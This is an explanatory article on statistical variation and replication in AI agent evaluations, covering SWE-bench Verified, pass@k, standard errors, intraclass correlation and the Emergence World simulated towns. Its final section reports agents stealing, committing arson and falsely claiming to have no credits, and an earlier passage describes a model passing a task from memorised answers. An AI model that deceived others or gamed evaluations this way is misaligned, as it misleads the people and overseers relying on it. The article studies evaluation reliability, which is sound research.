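# Single runs, replications and corrections in AI agent evaluation

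## What counts as a run, a replication and a correction

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, together with the software that runs it. To fix a bug or rebook a flight, for example, an agent reads the request, takes an action such as running a command or querying a database, reads the result, and repeats this process until it stops or reaches a limit. Researchers evaluate agents by scoring them on such tasks, and companies use the scores when deciding which models to deploy.

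An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, yet most published scores come from a single attempt at each task. Some authors repeat their own study, and occasionally other people rebuild it. Results also change after publication when someone finds a mistake or measures again with newer models and methods. Readers then find several different numbers for what looks like the same question.

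### The parts of an evaluation

A reported score depends on a model, a scaffold, an environment, a set of tasks and a scoring rule. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, and it can greatly affect the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds; it solved about 64% of the tasks in one and 35% in the other. They define an agent as a pair of model and scaffold, so changing either one makes a different agent.

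The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a copy of a code repository or a shop's order database. It can include a simulated person. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents in conversations where a second language model played the customer.

Scoring usually depends on the final state of the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a successful flight booking, which the evaluation checks by looking for the reservation in the database. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the correct one, but they acknowledge that an agent can pass without asking the customer for a confirmation that the shop's rules require.

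A run is one complete execution from a fixed starting state. It can be a coding agent's single attempt at a task, or the whole history of a population of agents in a simulated society such as Emergence World.

### One task, from prompt to score

In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported a small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checked each new username against a pattern that ended in `$`, which was meant to mark the end of the name. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with an invisible line break. The fix is to replace `$` with `\Z` in two places. The bug later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects.

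Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how the research group turns a bug report into a score. The evaluation starts in a container with no network access that holds the project's code as it was before the fix. Epoch AI deletes the later project history so that the agent cannot look up the human solution. The prompt contains the bug report, the available tools, a budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and an instruction not to change the tests.

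The model then works in a loop. At each step it receives everything so far and responds with a command, whose output is added to the input for the next step. On the Django bug, the first response might search for the file that holds the username pattern, the second might display the file, and the third might edit it. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or exceeds the budget.

The scoring software then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes both. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass if the bug is fixed. The second set checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else, using tests that already passed on the old code and should still pass. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* distinguishes resolved tasks,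 unresolved tasks, and errors, where there is no result because, for example, the container never started. The headline score is the share of tasks resolved. Errors stay in the total, so they can lower an agent's score. Epoch AI computes the score over 484 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

A model may fix the Django bug by recalling the answer rather than working it out. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the task's identifier, the model wrote out the bug report's details and the exact repair. A model that has memorised the answer will pass on every attempt, so more attempts will not expose the problem. This is a shared error, meaning an error common to all runs that use the same code, prompts and scoring.

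### Where chance enters

The most familiar source of chance is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. Output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, because of the hardware and software that serve the model.

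Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how this can make a model's answers vary. A server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly shifts the model's probabilities and can change which token it picks when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines sent one model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the company replaced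 the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

So people who run their own servers can get deterministic output, with some loss of speed. Users of a commercial service cannot make that change, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists further causes of nondeterminism outside their control, including unannounced updates to the model.

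A chance difference in wording affects an agent more than a chatbot, because each of the agent's responses becomes part of the input to every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of tokens and can end in quite different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread of scores across runs.

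Tools also add variation. In *EnvPilot* (2026), one version of an agent for setting up software solved 72, 70 and 67 of 112 tasks in three trials at temperature zero, and the paper lists network delays and varying responses from outside services among the possible causes. In τ-bench, the simulated customer phrases the same request differently each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids variation from tools by using ten simulated ones that always return the same output for the same input. Live data is harder to keep constant, because a web page that an agent uses to answer a question may have changed since someone wrote down the correct answer.

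Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows down under heavy traffic, though Anthropic did not measure this formally. Anthropic also found that a brief spike in memory use can crash a container with no spare memory, partway through a task that the agent might have finished.

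Some conditions stay the same across an afternoon of repeat runs and change only on another day or another machine. For example, many services insert the current date into the model's instructions, where the user does not see it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) varied that date through all of 2024 with everything else fixed, and success on short programming problems differed by up to 7 percentage points between the best and the worst date. Two ordinary days would usually differ by less. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions at temperature zero over one week. Two runs on the same date always gave the same score, so repeating the test within a day would have missed the differences of up to 4 points between dates.

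The machine an agent runs on can also affect the result. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider an agent would choose on its own. The agent chose Microsoft's own Azure, but the team had run the test under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path. They could not tell whether the name had influenced the choice, and repeat runs on that machine would not have revealed the problem.

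### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

When an agent's results vary between attempts, there are three common ways to measure whether it solves a task. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits work where a person or a test can pick out a good answer. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where people expect the agent to be right every time.

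Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The standard estimates are then:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent solves a task in 3 of 5 attempts, there are 10 possible pairs of attempts. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3.

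| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows that computing pass@2 directly from the observed rate of 0.6, as 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, gives a biased estimate. This calculation treats the two attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. The unbiased formula is right on average over many sets of five attempts, but it can be wrong for any one set. The table gives pass@3 as 1.0 only because this agent happened to fail just twice. If its true success rate is 0.6, it will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

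A benchmark score averages these figures over all tasks, so agents that behave differently can get the same score. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and one that solves each task half the time both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but their pass^2 scores are 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. Estimating pass^2 takes at least two attempts at each task, so a single-run study, in which each condition gets one run, cannot distinguish the two agents.

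A significance test does not make up for the missing runs either. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) ran every configuration once per task in its main experiment and compared the paired outcomes with a standard test. The authors point out that this test treats each outcome as fixed, so it does not measure how much a second run would differ. They repeated part of the experiment to measure that difference.

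### Four ways to check a result

Clemens (2015) counted 41 conflicting definitions of "replication" in the research literature. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) gives the Association for Computing Machinery's terms: repeatability means the same team uses the same setup, reproducibility means a different team uses the same setup, and replicability means a different team uses a different setup. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) instead uses reproducibility for work that reuses the original data and replicability for work that collects new data. If an outside team reruns an agent on the same setup, that is reproducibility under the Association's definitions but replicability under the National Academies'.

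The philosopher Edouard Machery's account, as summarised in lecture slides from Psicostat, is a better guide. It says that a replication keeps the fixed parts of an experiment the same and samples some of the random parts again. For agents, this means asking what stayed the same and what was new in each check.

Re-analysis keeps everything the same, including the recorded runs. An example is rescoring the stored repair for the Django bug. This can uncover a scoring mistake and takes little effort, so FORRT's *Understanding Reproductions and Replications* recommends it as a first step. Re-analysis cannot show whether the agent would write the same repair in a new run.

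A repeat run uses the same configuration but samples the random elements again. It shows how stable the result is, but it retains every flaw in the prompts and the scoring.

Rebuilding the experiment means writing the setup again, usually from the published description. The prompt wording, operating system and memory limits may all change. If the result still holds, that is strong evidence that it did not depend on one of those details. A different result is harder to interpret because any of the changes could have caused it.

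The last kind repeats the study later with newer models. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) separates direct replication, which changes as little as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis under new conditions. A study with newer models is closer to the second. If its results differ, the original may still have been right about the models it tested. Sometimes nobody can check, because companies retire old models. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) recommends treating its own scores as snapshots for that reason.

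Who conducts a replication also matters, because the original authors know details that are not in the paper and may repeat their own mistakes. An author-conducted replication is a new round of data collection by the original authors, and an independent replication is one by people who did not conduct the original study. Both terms refer to the attempt, whether or not it confirms the original finding.

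### Corrections and updates

A correction changes a published result because its data, scoring or analysis was wrong. An update is a new estimate made with new tasks, models or methods, and the old estimate may have been sound. According to its change log, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits on 12 February 2026 and reran key models, and scores rose significantly. This was an update because the earlier scores were for the same models in a weaker scaffold. The next day Epoch AI fixed a bug that had miscounted tokens for Google's models. The bug was an error, but Epoch AI expected no existing score to change, so there was no published result to correct.

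Benchmarks can need correcting too. A later version of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks removes several errors, and *SEATauBench* (2026) uses it instead of the original. The same agent may score differently on the two versions because of these corrections.

For an audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions, so many valid repairs fail. More runs would not fix this error, because the same tests would grade them. Even if every unaudited task is sound, the flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, whereas Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a different one, but this did not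 correct the scores already published.

The National Academies describe scientific claims as becoming more or less likely to be true as further research comes in. For claims about agents, it is hard to say how much more or less likely. Suppose a new agent scores three points higher than an old one in a single-run study. When the same team repeats the study five times, the lead shrinks to one point. An outside team rebuilds the experiment and finds the new agent two points behind, and then someone discovers that the original tests rejected valid answers. All of these results could be honest and correctly calculated, so a reader still has to decide which of them should change their belief, and by how much.

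## How much the same agent varies from run to run

A three-point lead from a single run means little if an agent's score can vary by three points between runs with the same setup. Several research groups have measured this variation by running the same agents many times. In their studies, a run is one attempt at every task in a benchmark.

### Ten runs of every agent

Bjarnason and colleagues collected the most data, 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, a minimal one of their own called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. They tested each of the six agents at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero, and ran each of these 12 settings ten times on all 500 tasks.

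Within each setting, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature zero had the widest gap, with scores from 60.6% to 66.6%, so a team that ran it only once could have reported either figure.

Two attempts at the same task by the model Qwen3-32B, both at temperature zero, show how such differences arise. The task was to let programmers loop directly over Django's Paginator, a class that splits long lists into pages. Both attempts began with the same 93 tokens, but then the model planned to search for the class in one and to check the Django source code in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file whose path it had guessed, and it ended up putting the new code in the wrong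 place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero, which people do to remove noise, made runs diverge later but did not stop them from diverging. For the model DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. The setting also lowered the agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

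An agent's results vary much more from run to run on individual tasks than in the total score. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so its results were mixed on about 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share was about 27%.

### The standard error of a benchmark score

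Even when an agent gets mixed results across runs on a third of the tasks, its total score moves by only a point or two, because lucky passes and unlucky failures largely cancel out.

Suppose an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ. Each attempt scores 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the score, called the within-task variance, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is zero for a task the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for a task the agent solves half the time.

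A benchmark score is the average over N tasks. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². Write v for the mean within-task variance. One run then has variance v/N, and the average of K runs has variance v/(NK). The standard error is the square root:

- standard error = √(v / (N × K))

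Take a benchmark of 500 tasks with v = 0.08, and two agents that each get one run:

- The standard error of each score is √(0.08/500) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 points.
- The standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 1.8 points.
- Two equally good agents will differ by more than 1.96 × 1.8 ≈ 3.5 points only 5% of the time.

With one run each, the two agents must differ by about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a three-point lead is too small. With five runs each, the required gap shrinks by a factor of √5, to about 1.6 points.

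These thresholds apply to the gap that a researcher observes. An agent that is truly 3.5 points better will show a larger gap than that only half the time, so a study that is meant to find a difference needs more runs than the threshold suggests. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many. For a true difference Δ and a single-run standard deviation σ, an 80% chance of a significant result takes this many runs of each agent:

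- n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. At the lowest observed σ, 0.7 points, 8 runs per agent are enough to detect a 1-point improvement.

Researchers can estimate v from repeat runs. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate of its variance is c(n − c) / (n(n − 1)). The average of this estimate over all tasks equals pass@1 minus pass^2, so readers can calculate the error bar for any paper that reports both. At the maximum v of 0.25, the single-run standard error on 500 tasks is 2.2 points. The median in Bjarnason and colleagues' data corresponds to a v of about 0.11.

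A single-run study cannot estimate v, but it can set an upper limit on it. The binomial formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N) for an average success rate p, treats all tasks as equally hard. When tasks differ in difficulty, p(1 − p) equals v plus the variance of difficulty across tasks, so the formula overstates the standard error for a fixed set of tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example. A small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times, in two sessions of four attempts. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the measured variation between runs came from the other 35. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points for one session, while the within-task variance gives 1.01.

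The calculation assumes that chance affects each task independently. A slow server can spoil many tasks in the same run, which makes the true spread larger than the calculated one. Comparing whole runs can test this assumption. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. The gap of 6 is well within the expected range, but one pair of sessions is a weak test.

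The same method works for tasks with partial credit, where the sample variance of the scores replaces pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). *RecurSciBench* (2026) computes its error bars this way. The agent system EvoScientist scored 0.505 in its initial state and 0.509 in an evolved one, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004. The improvement is about half the standard error of the difference, so the two states are indistinguishable on this measure.

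### A few tasks cause most of the noise

Because v is an average, a stable overall score can hide very unstable tasks. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran one coding agent five times on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. The overall quality index averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the formal checks every time, 1 never passed and 16 gave mixed results. These unstable combinations are half of the total, although *AgentLens* describes them as a small set. Passing or failing the checks accounted for about 60% of the variance in the index, and the rest came from scores assigned by a language model.

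Long tasks can produce larger differences between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out office work in real business software, often over more than 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made three attempts at a workflow for handling an employee's grievance and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points. The researchers reset the software to the same state before each attempt. Shi and colleagues trace such gaps to early choices, such as which application to open first, because an agent that spends 50 steps on a dead end may have too few left to recover.

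### When the tasks count as a sample

The standard error above estimates only how much the score would vary if the same agent attempted the same tasks again. That is the right measure for a team checking whether a new version of its agent beats the old one on a particular benchmark, because the tasks do not change between versions and the team can treat them as fixed.

A claim about fixing bugs in general is broader. The 500 tasks are then a sample of all the bugs that someone might have chosen, and a different 500 might have been easier or harder. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance for this case. If b is the variance of difficulty between tasks, then:

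- variance of the score = b/N + v/(N × K)

More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the agent in the 500-task example solves 60% of tasks on average. The total variance of one attempt at a random task is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Since v is 0.08, b is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16.

| Runs per task | Standard error on the same 500 tasks | Gap that two agents need on the same 500 tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind in general |
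|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

Even with unlimited runs, the last column would not fall below 1.8 points. The binomial formula is appropriate for a single run on randomly chosen tasks, where it gives the 2.2 points in the first row.

The binomial formula gives the wrong standard error when researchers apply it to the total number of attempts. Five runs of 500 tasks make 2,500 attempts, for which the formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point. That is too large if the score is meant to describe only those 500 tasks, and too small if it is meant to predict performance on new ones. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this calculation early in their paper, although it conflicts with the two-part formula they present later. The intervals in their results tables fit the later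 formula, since they are about as wide as the variation between questions implies.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of the uncertainty that comes from task difficulty, since a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The gap between the agents still varies from task to task. If one agent is better at database bugs and the other at display bugs, a benchmark with a different mix of bugs could reverse the result, no matter how many runs each agent gets.

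The two-part formula also shows how best to divide a fixed number of attempts. The second term depends only on the total number of attempts, while the first shrinks as tasks are added, so it is best to use as many different tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a case where b is five times v and the budget allows 400 attempts. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Once an evaluation uses every task in the benchmark, only repeat runs can make it more precise.

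*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), by contrast, reports 52 runs of each pairing it compares, all on one task. That many runs give a precise estimate of how much results vary on that task, but a different pairing might do better on another task.

*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design, calculates its uncertainty both by treating the tasks as a sample and by treating them as fixed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made three attempts at each task. The first method repeatedly draws 16 design tasks and 10 reimplementation tasks at random, with replacement, and then redraws the three attempts within each. The second redraws only the attempts and gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326. That interval applies only to repeat runs on the same tasks, and even for those it is probably a little too narrow, because redrawing from only three attempts understates their spread.

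### The intraclass correlation

The standard error describes the precision of a total. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting a second number as well, the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things measured. When those things are tasks, it combines the same two variances:

- ICC = b / (b + v)

In the 500-task example, the ICC is 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67. An ICC of 1 means that each task always gives the same result, and an ICC of 0 means that the tasks do not differ in difficulty, so all the variation is luck.

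Mustahsan and colleagues measured this variation on two sets of questions. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning, web searches and other tools. FRAMES has 824 questions that require combining facts from several documents, of which they drew 50 at random. The main agents attempted every question 64 times. A language model judged the answers, and any attempt that took more than two minutes counted as wrong.

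| Questions | Model with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Within-question variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The last column is calculated from the published ICC and between-question variance, and it changes how the other columns should be read. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's answers to a given question vary about twice as much as GPT-4o's, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the ICCs that GPT-5 is far more consistent. GPT-4o has a low ICC because it fails nearly all of these questions, so its results differ little from one question to another. GPT-4o's total score is also steadier, with a single-run standard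 error over 26 questions of about 4 points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.

For the same reason, their advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves is too strict. On FRAMES, GPT-5 is 14 points more accurate but has a lower ICC. With 64 attempts per question, that lead is about 20 times its standard error on these 50 questions. The ICC measures how well one attempt separates hard questions from easy ones, but judging whether a score will hold up requires v.

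Few attempts can also make an ICC look too high. On GAIA level 1, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 0.65 with two attempts per question to 0.56 with 64. The main reason is that the method takes the variance of the question averages as b. Averages of two attempts still contain a lot of luck, which the method then counts as differences in difficulty. *PhysDesignBench* uses a version that subtracts this luck:

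- ICC = (MS_task − MS_error) / (MS_task + (K − 1) × MS_error)

MS_task is K times the variance of the task averages, and MS_error is the variance left over after accounting for differences between tasks and between whole runs. This ICC ignores differences between whole runs, so it does not fall if every task scores five points lower in one run, even though that run's total does.

### Configurations that finish only sometimes

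In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) applied the ICC to agent configurations rather than tasks, to test whether one run can show which configuration is best. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distances to galaxies from images or to predict how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, the handling of the model's reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks.

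About a fifth of the runs ran out of time before giving an answer. In 42% of the pairings of a configuration with a task, some of the five runs finished and others did not. The share was 18% for a set of astronomy questions and 72% for RNA folding. With only one run per task, chance would have determined whether many of these configurations were recorded as working or broken.

Among the runs that finished, differences between configurations explained 39% of the variance in scores. Excluding finished runs that were hardly genuine attempts, such as those that used the wrong specialist model, raised the figure to 46%. These percentages are ICCs, but they describe differences between configurations, so they are not comparable with Mustahsan and colleagues' figures for questions. Both percentages also leave out unfinished runs, which have no score, so the agents are less predictable than the ICCs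 alone suggest.

Averaging several runs makes the comparison more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n runs:

- reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Wiedmann and colleagues aim for a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold. With an ICC of 0.46, reaching it takes 4.7 runs, so they advise using about five. With all finished runs included, it takes 6.2. On the astronomy questions it takes 54, even among genuine attempts. Nearly every run there relied on the same weak specialist model, so reliability was low because the configurations hardly differed.

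Five runs can be enough to rank configurations broadly but too few to estimate any one configuration's score precisely. On the galaxy task, the 95% interval around a five-run mean was, on average, plus or minus 92% of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist model's. On RNA folding, it was plus or minus 13% of that gap.

### Why the best run is followed by a worse one

If a team runs an agent five times and publishes the best score, a repeat run will probably score lower, because the best run was partly lucky. This effect is called regression to the mean. When scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the agent's true level, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. In the 500-task example, where the standard deviation is 1.3 points, those gaps are about 1.5 and 1.9 points. Devstral-2's best score in ten nano-agent runs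 at temperature zero was 66.6%, but its average was 63.8%. Someone who repeated the best run should expect a score nearly three points lower, even if neither side made an error.

The same effect can occur on a leaderboard when every team submits a single run. If 20 equally good agents each get one run on the 500 tasks, the winner's score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. Choosing an agent using one set of runs and reporting its score from a fresh set avoids this.

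Using the median run avoids most of the problem, though it can introduce another bias. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, reports the median of three runs for each task. The agent Hy3 scored 9.8% by this method, lower than in any of its three rounds (11.2%, 12.1% and 12.2%). If an agent does well on a task in only one of three attempts, the median excludes that result.

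The ICC gives the fraction of a lead over the mean that remains, on average, when a run is repeated. With Wiedmann and colleagues' figure of 0.39, a configuration that scores 10 points above average in one run should score about 4 points above average in the next. If the 10-point lead is instead the average of five runs, the reliability is 0.76, and the expected lead is about 7.6 points.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) took 50 tasks with scores already on record from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and ran five agents on each task five more times. They sorted every result into pass, partial or fail. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks had results in more than one category over the five repeats.

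Among tasks with unstable repeats, those recorded as passes scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on repetition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those recorded as failures scored 0.27 to 0.67 higher. Some of this comes from the calculation itself, because an unstable task that starts with a top score will almost always score lower when repeated. The average change over all tasks is more informative, and it was close to zero for every agent. If the agents had become worse since the original runs, the gains on recorded failures would not have offset the losses on recorded passes.

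A reader who looks only at successes can see passes turn into failures, but misses the changes in the other direction. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 68 of 180 recorded passes changed to a failure in at least one of five runs. On 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 every time. A demonstration built from its successful runs would show twice as many tasks as the agent can complete reliably.

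The share of unstable tasks also varied when the experiment was repeated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% of the 87 tasks changed category, but when Sediqin and colleagues ran the same configuration again on 50 of those tasks, 46% changed category. A random draw of 50 should have contained about 13 unstable tasks, but they found 23. They attribute the gap to having only five runs per task, but chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Something in the service or the setup may have changed between the two sets of runs.

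### Where one run is nearly enough

Some agents' results hardly vary from run to run on some benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, reports five runs of the model Astra on 50 tasks, with only the tasks' random seed changed. Astra completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four of the five, and six in none. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, so extra attempts would have added almost nothing to its score. The mean within-task variance was 0.008, a tenth of the value in the 500-task example. The benchmark also has a tenth as many tasks, so the standard error of a single run is again 1.3 points, or less than one task.

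One run can also be enough to detect a large difference. At the noise levels that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, a single run of each agent is usually enough to detect a 10-point gap, and a 5-point gap takes one to three. Devstral-2 solves almost twice as many tasks in nano-agent as in R2E-Gym, a difference large enough to see without ten runs.

A ranking can be more stable than the scores behind it. In *Accelerate Bench*, the standard deviation of an agent's score over three rounds was as high as 3.9 points. But the same agents came first, second and last among the eight in every round, because their scores were far enough from those of the agents ranked next to them. The agents ranked third and fourth swapped places, as did those ranked fifth to seventh. A single round would therefore have been misleading only about the order of agents with similar scores.

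Scores near zero also vary little from run to run, but they do not separate agents well. In *SaaS-Bench*, no agent fully completed more than 3.8% of the 106 tasks. One run is enough to establish that these agents rarely finish such work, but not which of them is best, because the top agents completed four tasks (3.8%) and those just behind them completed two (1.9%).

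## What one long run can show

A benchmark run contains hundreds of separate tasks, so much of the luck averages out. In a simulated society, agents talk, trade and vote together for days. An early accident can affect everything that follows, so one run shows only one way the society could develop, however many agents take part.

Emergence World, a simulated town, is a prominent example. The startup Emergence AI introduced it in a May 2026 blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) then described the full design in *Emergence World*.

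### Five worlds with different models

Emergence AI set up five copies of the town, each with ten agents, for runs of 15 days. In four of the copies, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. All five had the same rules, the same ten characters, the same map of more than 40 locations and the same set of about 120 tools.

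Each agent loses energy constantly and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days the agents present their achievements and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give credits away or steal them. Agents can propose new laws at the town hall, and a proposal that wins 70% approval takes effect, even if it deletes another agent.

The crime count covers successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The agents' instructions describe all three as crimes, but other instructions encourage conflict. Every agent needs "influence", and the prompt lists punching as one way to gain it, just before warning that violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" is told to provoke disputes, and the "intel specialist" is told to take what it can. Every world used these prompts, so repeat runs would not show how many of the crimes depend on them.

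The prompt also tells each agent which model it runs on. A Grok agent may therefore act partly on what it has learned about Grok's reputation. Switching models also changed this line of the prompt, so the comparison does not completely isolate the model's effect.

The five worlds ended very differently:

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
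| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Crimes levelled off around the time seven agents died |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | All agents dead after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | All agents dead within seven days, with no votes cast |

The crime totals come from the blog post; Akkil and colleagues count 237 in the mixed world.

### A disclaimer and a headline

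Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and published one "representative" run of each. According to Akkil and colleagues, the numbers varied between runs, but each world's general course was the same. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They also say they chose cheaper models to save money, so the results may not apply to each company's best model.

Two weeks after the blog post, Angelo (2026) reported the results for Fortune in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, whose full headline adds that "Claude was the safest". Angelo describes five simulations and mentions neither the repeat runs nor the disclaimer. Other coverage also treated each world as evidence of what its model is like. heise online's *Research simulation* describes Claude as building "a kind of pony farm". Six months after the blog post, the summary of Yetman (2026), *Researchers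 Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, still contrasted models that made stable homes with models that burned everything down.

Even if these five runs were typical, the ranking would depend on the measure. The Gemini world had the most crimes in total, but as Gizmodo noted, the Grok world lasted only four days. Both had about 46 crimes per day. The Gemini world tied with the Claude world for first place on survival.

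The Claude world also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had no credits left when the records showed it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 7 such cases in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. Claude's agents had more time to deceive each other than Grok's, but Gemini's had just as long.

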